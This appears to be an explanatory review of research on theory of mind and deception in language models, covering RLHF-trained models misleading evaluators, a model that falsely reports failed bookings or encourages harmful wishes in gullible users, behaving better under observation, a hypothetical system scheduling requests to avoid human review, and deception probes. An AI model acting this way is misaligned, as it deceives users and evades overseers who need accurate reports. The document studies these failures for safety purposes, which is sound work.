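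Six models attempted 600 of these tasks, and 40 people attempted them through a visual interface. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to outperform people, although its success varied more across settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed about as well as people on false-belief goals.

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what. For false-belief goals, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of producing the beliefs were about an eighth of its odds of answering the questions correctly. For GPT-5, the difference between acting and answering wasn't significant, but the strict significance threshold could miss a small difference.

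This suggests that the gap between prediction and action has narrowed when a model knows everything relevant. The characters in these tasks have no wishes to discover, and they act only when the model moves them. When a model has to ask a listener questions to learn what they know and value, the newest MindGames result is o3's 6%. On SimpleToM, GPT-5 still showed a large gap. None of these studies tested a leading model released in 2026, so the gaps may have shrunk since.

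All six models did better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, but it is a weak one because people showed the same difference. False beliefs also take more work to produce, since the model has to control both what a character sees and what the character doesn't see. The researchers chose the goals, so a high score shows that a model can carry out whichever goal it is given, but does not show which beliefs it would try to produce if it chose for itself.

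### Consequences for the proposed lines

A developer who banned a system from modeling people might use these tests to check whether the ban had worked. A low score would be weak evidence that it had, since a one-line reminder can bring out an ability that the test misses without it. The ban might also do little to prevent persuasion. If o3 can persuade people while learning almost nothing about them, a system with only a crude model of its overseer might do so too. The system would still lose much of its ability to tutor, which depends on finding out where a particular student has gone wrong.

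Standards based on false beliefs have the advantage of not requiring a plan. If a model's long, confident lists of facts regularly leave reviewers with false beliefs, the definition from Park and colleagues can count this as deception, even if the model never considered what a particular reviewer believed. The traditional definition would be hard to apply here because it is unclear which belief such a model intended to cause. Neither definition clearly covers a winning move in MindGames, which leaves the target ignorant of two facts but not necessarily wrong about anything. Sobel's definition does cover it, because a full account would have given the target better beliefs.

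A stop gradient inside the model's planning would have no effect on a system that persuades by habit, because such a system doesn't compare messages by their predicted effect on the listener. The restriction would have to apply during training, when the habit forms. Path-specific training could in principle do this, because it withholds credit for a message's effect on the overseer's belief. An overseer who inspected only the finished model for signs of planning could miss the habit.

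The program in MindGames also suggests a way to apply the reasons test, which accepts influence that works through evidence. An overseer could extract the factual claims from a report and give them to a simple program that responds only to those claims. If the reviewer approved the patch and the program didn't, something other than those facts may have persuaded the reviewer. The gap between 51% and 2% shows how large the difference can be, though part of it came from ties that people resolved in the persuader's favor. The method would also miss selective reports, because the program treats every stated fact as true and doesn't account for omissions. It would approve a faulty patch if the report mentioned only the favorable facts.

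## When skill at predicting people turns into deception

Theory-of-mind tests don't show whether a system that gets better at predicting people will also deceive them more. The skill might lead to deception by itself, or it might only make deception possible for a system that already has something to gain. Experiments with children have varied the skill, while experiments with language models have mostly varied the incentive to deceive.

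### Children who learn to lie

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding and colleagues (2015) studied three-year-olds who didn't yet lie. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the procedure. A child hid a candy under one of two cups while a researcher's eyes were closed. The researcher then asked where the candy was and chose the cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the candy only by lying. A child who won ten candies could keep a favorite sticker. The researchers selected 42 children who had told the truth on all ten trials.

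They randomly assigned these children to learn about beliefs or, in the control group, about physical concepts. In the belief training, for example, children found out that a pencil box didn't contain pencils, and then had to say what someone else would think was in it. After six sessions, the children who had learned about beliefs lied more than the control group, and the difference lasted for more than a month.

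This is good evidence that a lack of skill can keep someone honest. But the children already had a reason to lie, since they had just lost ten candies in a row by telling the truth, and they could not use their new understanding to help anyone in the game. Children in the control group also lied more and more over six days of testing after the training, though still less than the trained children. They may have learned to lie partly by playing a game that rewarded it.

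Older children told kinder lies in a similar experiment. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag or crumpled paper. The research assistant who handed it over said she had chosen it herself, and later asked how the child liked it. A child who praised the present to her but told a second assistant the truth had told a prosocial lie, one intended to benefit someone else.

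Gao and colleagues started with 115 children and excluded 35 who already told such lies and 14 who missed part of the study. Of the remaining 66, 32 spent four weekly sessions discussing stories about what characters think and want, while 34 discussed stories about physical events. The table shows average scores.

| Measure | Group | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
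| Theory of mind (0 to 8) | Trained | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Theory of mind (0 to 8) | Control | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
| Prosocial lying (0 to 2) | Trained | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Prosocial lying (0 to 2) | Control | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Training in the same general skill thus led children to tell selfish lies in a game that rewarded lying and polite lies in a situation that called for politeness. This fits the idea that incentives and norms determine how people use the skill. But the training in the second experiment taught more than theory of mind. In one of its stories, a girl gets her friend off a swing by falsely claiming that the friend's mother wants her home. The children also discussed what a character could do or say to change another character's mind, which is practice in planning as well as prediction. A different student teacher led each group, so the teachers could also account for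 some of the difference.

Studies that observe children without training them link theory of mind to both selfish and helpful behavior. Gao and colleagues cite two meta-analyses from 2021 that found small positive links between theory of mind and lying, one of which found links of similar size for selfish and prosocial lies. They also cite a 2016 meta-analysis that connects theory of mind with helpful behavior more generally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, changed the hide-and-seek game so that lying benefited someone else. Among 109 children aged three to five, those who understood false beliefs better told more of these lies.

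Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Understanding that people want different things, understanding who has access to which facts, and being able to suppress an impulse all predicted how the children's lying developed, but understanding false beliefs did not. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites a study in which preschoolers with higher theory-of-mind scores were less likely to cheat in a guessing game. If skill alone produced dishonesty, we would expect a more consistent pattern.

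### The same task with a different reward

Researchers can change a language model's incentives while keeping its starting abilities the same. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. The assistant can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution when none of the three available has it. If the assistant claims that one does, the customer will be pleased until the television arrives.

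The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. When people rate a conversation as soon as it ends, they have to guess how their decision will turn out. Liang and colleagues compare two values:

V_foresight = E[U | what the customer believes after the conversation]

V_hindsight = E[U | how a simulator represents the facts]

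U is how well the purchase serves the customer. The assistant can raise the first value by making the customer too optimistic, but not the second, because the simulator that predicts the outcome isn't given what the assistant said. The assistant's statements affect the second value only through what the customer decides to buy.

Liang and colleagues assigned a utility of −1 to buying a product without the required feature and 0 to buying nothing. If the product had the feature, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,250 for a suitable television when the cheapest one was $1,000 would get 0.8. The false claim about 8K therefore leads to a utility of −1 and the honest answer leads to 0, although the false claim may earn the better rating at first.

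Liang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model in both ways, with a larger language model playing the customer. When the customer gave immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero, but both rose when the customer saw a simulated outcome before rating. They found the same contrast in restaurant recommendations and course advice, and the second method also did better in a study with human participants. Since both assistants started with the same abilities, the change in reward must explain why one of them became misleading.

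Training on immediate approval can also encourage paltering. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating above 80%. In a shopping task, it also increased paltering, empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims.

Hindsight works well in the shopping task because the researchers have a table of every product's true features. But a simulator that didn't know about a fault in a software patch would predict a good outcome, and the model would be rewarded for hiding the fault. The method also does the opposite of MONA, which withholds rewards for later outcomes so that a system won't learn to manipulate them.

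### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how such training affected human evaluators. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward based on earlier human judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two easiest tests for a problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

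| Task | Increase in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests. A program from the untrained model passed 58.3% of the full set and often failed the evaluator's first test.

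When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This again suggests that the reward caused the misleading behavior. It is weaker evidence that the models learned to predict their evaluators, because a program adapted to easy tests will pass the easy tests a student writes even if the model represents nothing about students.

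The size of the effect is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, didn't receive the passages at all, so it couldn't check whether an answer was correct. The answering model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran this setup, their trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

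They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original experiment. When they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. When the original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full passages either, they replied that those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

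Their rerun covered only the question-answering task with the general reward and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. So it doesn't explain away the finding that people accepted more wrong answers, but it changes what the finding means. The original model had no honest way to win approval, and it became more persuasive. When a model could find the right answer in the passage, training for approval also made it more accurate. An overseer should therefore worry most about rewarding approval on tasks that a model can't do or that nobody can check.

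Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering to be reliable.

### Learning which users to mislead

A model often knows something about the user it is talking to, unlike with a paid evaluator. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model does with that knowledge. They repeatedly trained a Llama 3 model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users.

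In one task, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the lie, but the incentive to avoid mentioning the error remained, and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

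In another task, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that they would give harmful encouragement a good rating. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist, while other users were independent and gave better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while still giving the others appropriate advice.

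This takes little reward, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose gameable users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for good advice, while everyone else does the reverse.

| Policy | Average reward with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 1.00 |

A model that couldn't tell users apart would earn the most reward by giving everyone good advice. In this setting, a model that can recognize susceptible listeners can earn more reward by behaving harmfully toward them, but only because the reward comes from their approval. A good therapist would use the same ability to take extra care with a gullible patient.

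The experiment by Williams and colleagues is the clearest case of listener modeling put to a bad use. They could give one trained model two nearly identical prompts that differed in the user's character, and get good advice for one user and encouragement for the other. The difference must come from how the model responded to the description of the user. In Wen's study, the model knew nothing about the individual evaluators, so it could only learn tactics that worked on people in general.

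The behavior still may not involve predicting anyone's beliefs. The model could have learned to associate certain kinds of description with certain kinds of reply. Williams and colleagues found that the result didn't depend on telling the model that gameable users were gullible, but the model could have picked up other cues. All the users were simulated, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would respond this way.

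Targeted behavior is hard for an overseer to find. If 2% of conversations are affected, a random sample of 20 will contain none of them about two thirds of the time. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't distinguish the targeting model from the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

When the researchers let a trained model reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit. The training had never used such reasoning, so this habit probably developed along with the behavior. An overseer who searched the reasoning for malicious plans would rarely find any, and the stated good intentions may not be what produced the advice. People's accounts of themselves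 can be similarly unreliable. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* reports that children aged four and five may predict that they will tell the truth when a lie would benefit only themselves, and then lie for the reward.

### What greater skill adds

Comparing different models is a less reliable way to separate skill from incentive, because models differ in both. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared how often models faked their answers. It found no sign, across six versions of open models, that training on preferences increased faking. Among eight Qwen3 models, those that reasoned before answering faked slightly less often than those that didn't (3.6% compared with 5.5%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Larger reasoning models seemed to fake more. With so few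 models, these tests could easily miss a real effect, and size is only a rough guide to how well a model predicts people.

Theory also gives reason to expect skill to matter. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) ranks agents by how many layers of other minds they can represent. The simplest agents react to events without modeling anyone. Agents one level up model others as simple reactors, and agents above them can also predict how those agents' beliefs will change. In this framework, an agent can't correctly infer the intentions of one that models more deeply, which leaves it open to manipulation. But the deeper agent manipulates only because doing so increases its payoff, and the same kind of modeling also supports communication.

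Alon and colleagues propose a defense that a weaker agent can use without becoming as capable as the other agent. The weaker agent compares the other's behavior with the behavior it expects. If they don't match, it stops trusting its model of the other agent and acts defensively, even if that leaves it worse off. In a game where one player offers to split some money, for example, the other can refuse and leave both with nothing. An overseer could similarly stop approving a model's work when its reports no longer fit the expected pattern, without knowing how the reports mislead. A more capable agent can learn to plan around this defense too, but the threat of refusal limits what it can gain.

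In the training experiments, incentives led models with the same initial skill to deceive, while in the experiments with children, skill led to deception where an incentive already existed. A direct test for AI systems would vary both skill and incentive. Developers could train two versions of several models with different theory-of-mind scores, rewarding one version for immediate approval and the other for checked accuracy. If skill alone were responsible, better predictors would deceive more under both rewards. If skill mainly amplified the effect of the incentive, the difference in deception between the two versions would grow with skill.

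### Behaving differently under observation

Recognizing a test is a practical case of overseer modeling, because the model has learned that someone is watching and will judge the result. This can make the test misleading. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. If it reports 99% of the faults it finds when it thinks it is being tested and 60% otherwise, it will report about 91% of faults in testing (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60) but only 62% in real use (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.60).

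On one view, a substantial change in behavior when oversight is absent is clear evidence that a model was only pretending to be aligned. Critics object that people act differently in front of their boss than at home, usually without trying to deceive anyone. A cleaning robot might tidy a room only when its overseer is watching because it received rewards only then. It would have learned a bad habit, without necessarily planning to give a false impression. Defenders of the first view reply that such a robot is still dangerous, and may be harder to catch than a deliberate deceiver because there is no plan to find.

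The 29-point gap is a problem under either interpretation for an overseer deciding whether to rely on the test score. To tell whether the gap reflects deception, the overseer needs to know whether the model behaves well when observed in order to influence what the overseer believes about its behavior at other times. The table shows what three kinds of system would probably do in four experiments.

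| Change | Habit learned under observation | Deference to an overseer who is present | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer is watching, but the only sign of this is one the model never met in training | Good behavior may disappear | Good behavior continues | Good behavior continues |
| The model learns that the overseer already has full records of its unobserved work | No change | No change | Less reason to behave well |
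| The overseer is watching but has no power to correct or reward the model | No change | No change | Less reason to behave well |
| The overseer asks how the model behaves when nobody is watching | May not know | Answers honestly | Gives a false answer if it expects to be believed |

No single row is decisive. A deceiver might keep behaving well because it doesn't believe what the overseer says about the records, or because it hopes for leniency. A model with a learned habit might describe itself wrongly without meaning to mislead. But if good behavior under observation disappeared only when it could no longer improve the overseer's opinion, habit and deference would be poor explanations.

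The right remedy also depends on which reading is correct. A developer could correct a habit by rewarding good work in situations that don't look like tests. The same training might teach a deceptive model only that tests can look like ordinary work. It would then behave well in more situations, but for the same reason as before.

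## Whether a model's internals reveal the difference

If behavior doesn't show whether a model is deceptive, an overseer might look for deception in its internals. Skeptics argue that there may be nothing recognizable to find, because deceptiveness isn't a simple property of thoughts. On this view, a system deceives its overseers because its situation makes deception useful for reaching its goals. A system that is good at discovering useful facts may discover this one through a series of steps, none of which looks deceptive.

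### Deception without a deceptive thought

Skeptics illustrate this with a made-up AI system that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, and an internal mechanism now shuts down any thought leading toward deceiving someone.

1. The system prepares an unusually long set of instructions and checks the plan for flaws. It notices that long instructions have caused delays in the past. Extrapolating from this pattern, it estimates a chance of more than 1% that the lab will be out of action for 200 years.
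2. The delays really happen because people review long instructions and sometimes reject them. The system doesn't remember any rejections, because its developers left those cases out of its training so that it wouldn't learn to resist interruption.
3. It can't ask itself how to avoid human review, because the mechanism blocks that thought. But it can ask which instructions cause delays, and it finds that novelty matters as well as length. Its next thoughts come too close to the reviewers, and the mechanism stops them.
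4. Another part of the system notices that the reasoning has stalled and tries a general technique, restating the problem in abstract form. The lab and its operators become points in a network. Each operator's tendency to check instructions carefully becomes a number on one of the connections.
5. The system searches the network and finds a solution. It should wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests first.

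The mechanism doesn't respond to this plan because it has never had to recognize deception in a network. Extending the mechanism to networks might damage the system's ability to play strategy games or plan routes. Checking for flaws, investigating delays and restating problems are useful and harmless by themselves, and developers can't remove these abilities without making the system much less capable. A system could therefore seem honest for a long time, then start to mislead people when it first combines its abilities in a certain way.

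The argument leaves developers two ways to prevent deception. They could build a system whose goals deception really wouldn't serve, so that it could freely consider whether to deceive and decide against it. Or they could make sure the system never combines its abilities in a way that lets it discover and exploit the benefits of deception. Skeptics think this would take a much deeper understanding of the system's reasoning than developers would need to penalize deceptive thoughts.

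Skeptics admit that the story is contrived, but say that any system able to solve hard problems will have some combination of abilities that its developers didn't foresee. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often such a combination would lead to deception. One reply to the skeptics is that developers could train the system to report its reasoning faithfully, so that it would explain why it had chosen that weekday. Skeptics answer that a system can understand its own reasoning without caring about reporting it, and that training might instill honest reporting only in easy cases.

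An overseer in the story could also look for the numbers in the network that predict how carefully each operator will check. These work much like a belief predictor, and the system selects a plan that reduces the checking. If the overseer changed those numbers and the schedule changed too, the overseer would learn that the schedule depended on avoiding review. The argument is therefore stronger against detectors that recognize familiar deceptive thoughts than against methods that trace what a decision depends on. But the overseer would still have to discover that the numbers represented people.

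### How models keep track of beliefs

Researchers have had some success in finding the part of this computation that predicts beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories such as one in which a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the two versions. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" followed each story.

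Zhu and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. Each probe computed

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activity of one attention head, a component that moves information between words. The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ converts the result into a probability. Some probes estimated whether the statement was true in the story, and others estimated whether Noor believed it.

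In Mistral-7B, many attention heads contained enough information to tell whether the statement was true. Most heads did no better than chance on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers allowed more than 80% accuracy. This shows that the model contains the information, but not whether it uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers pushed the activations in various directions while the model answered questions about what characters believed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

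| Direction of the push | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| The character believes the statement | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| The character believes the statement, but it is false | 85 | 66 | 58 |

Random pushes had almost no effect, so the last direction seems to play some part in how Mistral answers these questions. The result is less convincing for a second model, DeepSeek-7B. The same kind of push raised its false-belief score from 47% to 74% but lowered its true-belief score from 73% to 63%. The share of stories where it got both versions right barely changed, from 37% to 38%. The push may have made DeepSeek more likely to say that characters are mistaken without making it better at identifying which ones are.

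*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model works out what a character in a story believes. In the stories, two characters each fill a container, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. If that character couldn't see the other one fill their container, the right answer about that container is "unknown".

They concluded that Llama-3-70B-Instruct labels each character, container and drink according to whether it came first or second in the story. When a question mentions Carla and her cup, the model uses their labels to find the matching drink's label, then uses that label to look back and fetch the drink itself. If the story says that one character can watch the other, a further label lets the model fetch information about the character being watched.

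To test this account, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on pairs of stories and copied activations from one run into the other. Suppose that in the original story Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee, and the question is about Carla's drink. In the paired story, Carla comes first and pours tea. When the researchers copied activations from after layer 56 of the paired run into the original run, the model answered "tea", so those activations must already have contained the drink itself. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. These activations apparently contained a pointer to the first drink in the story, which was beer in the original.

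This is stronger evidence than a probe alone could give, because the researchers predicted a strange error and then produced it. They ran each test on 80 simple cases, using only stories the model could answer questions about correctly. They report that the mechanism also appears on the stories Zhu and colleagues used. They think models use lookbacks for many kinds of reasoning, so a developer who disabled this mechanism to stop a model from modeling people would probably damage much of its other reasoning.

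Neither study gives the model a reason to prefer that a character believe one thing over another, so the results are evidence about belief predictors but not about selection rules. The characters are also fictional third parties, and a model might represent the person it is talking to differently.

### Finding reliable examples of deception

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), who are mainly interested in strategic deception, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough of these examples.

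Behavior can look like deliberate deception without involving any thought about what others believe. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, but a stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body. A dog that only wants to play in the garden may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets it let out. If its owner looks skeptical and the dog keeps whining, it has probably learned a habit and isn't thinking about what its owner believes. The same doubt applies to the loan model in the MONA experiments, which hinted at applicants' nationality through its tone. Smith and colleagues guess that it had a reflex for describing some nationalities more critically, but they think finding out would take further investigation.

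A second problem is that a model may treat a test as roleplay and so may not intend to fool anyone. One test tells the model that it is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and calm face between lines of dialogue. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

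Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to drop the claim. They had less trouble getting it to drop identities that were obviously pretend, so its claim to be Qwen may have been a sincere mistake rather than a lie.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find that none is enough alone:

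- Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. They would still have to deal with roleplay and changing beliefs.
- They could use the model's written reasoning to label its answers. This would label any deception that the model doesn't write about as honest, and a detector might learn only to recognize written plans to deceive.
- They could train a known belief into a model. They would then have to check that the model had really adopted it.
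- They could study deception in realistic settings, where a model's actions may contradict its words. But these settings usually allow more explanations for what the model did.
- They could train a detector on simple deception and hope that it also works on strategic deception. It might, but without good examples nobody could show that it did.

Even with perfect labels, a detector needs the cases it is meant to catch to have something in common. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays a particular kind of attack. An opponent can notice the pattern and prepare for it, but the program may have no internal representation of that attack and may work out each move from scratch by searching ahead. A model could similarly deceive in a recognizable pattern without representing deception internally, which is close to the skeptics' point. Smith and colleagues don't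 think this makes detecting deception hopeless, because whether cases of deception share internal signs is an empirical question.

### What deception probes have detected

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an influential 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on new situations, including concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety tests. Logistic regression, the simple kind of probe that Zhu's study used, was best at separating deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception.

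In the insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives a confidential tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Smith and colleagues question whether a lie here is strategic deception, since the model may only be playing the deceitful bot that the prompt seems to call for.

Other work suggests that deception has no single location inside a model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive arguments for wrong answers from honest arguments. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions trained to reason. The researchers then removed the direction a probe had used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no useful direction remained. They found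 about 20 directions in one model and nearly 100 in others. These directions might reflect many kinds of deception, or they might be many traces of the same few features of a deceptive argument.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) used a different tool, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features that people can try to interpret. These features failed to detect lying in a game but showed some clear patterns in responses to insider-trading prompts. However, the researchers had sorted those responses by whether the model traded, only found a trade, or refused, and a pattern that separates trading from refusing may have nothing to do with deception.

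Detection rates depend heavily on how many false alarms an overseer will accept. Researchers often report a score called AUROC, which is the probability that a detector rates a random deceptive example as more suspicious than a random honest one. *AgentDecept* reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false statements by AI agents. But with false alarms limited to 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught fewer than a fifth of the deceptive cases.

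| What the probe detects | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Deceptive cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 0.979 | 2% | 56.8% |
| False statements | 0.979 | 1% | 18.9% |
| False statements, concealment or equivocation | 0.943 | 2% | 35.9% |

The deceptive agents in this test were Gemini models, but the probe was applied to the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed a record of the agents' actions. The probe therefore detected signs of deception in the record, without access to the computation that produced it. This may be useful for monitoring, but it can't reveal a selection rule that leaves no trace in an agent's outputs or actions.

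### The same words, true and false

The best evidence that probes can detect more than suspicious wording comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They trained probes to detect statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts. In most, someone asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the model's reply is either true or false.

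The researchers first tested the probes on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their official one. After each action, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested. They supplied both "yes" and "no" as answers and measured the difference in the probe's output. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. After the largest Qwen agent began sabotage, one type of probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of its steps than a monitor based on another large model did, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

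A 1% false-alarm rate can still be too high. If one step in a thousand were sabotage, even a probe that caught every case would raise about ten false alarms for each correct alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives could be a problem in realistic use.

They also tested the probe on lies that nobody could identify from the text. They used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Each had a hidden goal, such as inventing citations when asked about AI safety, and had learned to deny it. In one comparison, two of these models denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

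The probe's AUROC was above 90% for five of the eight models, a little over 80% for two, and 63% for the last, which was trained to underperform at math. A simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to admit a lie with how likely it was to deny one, did about as well, with a median of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%. Models trained to lie often don't hide it well, as Smith and colleagues point out, so these results may not carry over to a model that hides its lies better.

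One of the eight shows how hard it is to say what such a model believes. When its instructions say the user is a business customer, it steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. When they say the user has a free account, it behaves normally. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different character for free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. But the probe could instead have missed a lie, and an overseer wouldn't know which explanation was right.

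### Tutors, tact and selective reports

An overseer also needs to know whether a probe gives false positives when a model plans around a listener's beliefs in order to help. In the evaluations that Hollinsworth and colleagues describe, the honest examples come from agents doing their official tasks and from models giving truthful answers or denials. None of these evaluations compares deception with tutoring, tact or honest persuasion. A probe that responded to any planning about other people's beliefs might do well on such tests, because ordinary work involves little of it, and then wrongly flag deception whenever a tutor chose an example to suit a student.

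A probe that really detects knowing falsehoods should not flag a tutor who says only true things. But even a perfect one would classify some cases differently than most overseers would, because Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately left out intent and misleading truths, which the table shows can matter a lot.

| Message | Contains a knowing falsehood | An overseer should object |
|---|---|---|
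| A tutor's example, chosen to correct a student's mistake | No | No |
| A full report on a faulty patch | No | No |
| A true but selective report on a faulty patch | No | Yes |
| Telling a friend that a terrible poem "wasn't terrible" | Yes | Probably not |
| Telling a child that the Earth's orbit is a circle | Yes | Probably not |

A follow-up question might give the probe a falsehood to detect when a report is true but misleading. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) suggests asking a model whether it answered as the user would expect if they had full information, supplying "yes" as the reply, and checking whether that reply registers as a lie. The "yes" would be true if the report was complete but false if it left out the fault, because a reviewer with full information would expect the report to mention it.

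This would fit an overseer's concerns well, and the sabotage experiments show that a probe can judge replies that researchers supply. But this works only if the model recognizes that its report was misleading. A model that used favorable phrases out of habit might sincerely think it had answered well. A human simulator is also a problem because it would reply "yes", as a reviewer who trusted the report would expect.

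### Making a model treat others like itself

Another approach is to change a model's internals so that it deceives less. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) drew on empathy research, including some studies that found that unusually altruistic people's brains respond more similarly to their own distress and to other people's. The researchers therefore trained language models to process certain sentences about someone else in the same way as matching sentences about the models themselves.

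One pair of sentences describes a plan to steal an item. In the first, "you" plan to steal it and have to suggest a room to yourself. In the second, Bob plans to steal it and you have to suggest a room to him. Training reduces

L = (1/d) Σ (a_self,i − a_other,i)²

The two a terms are the model's activations on the first and second sentence at one chosen layer, and d is the number of activations compared. L is zero when the two sets of activations are identical.

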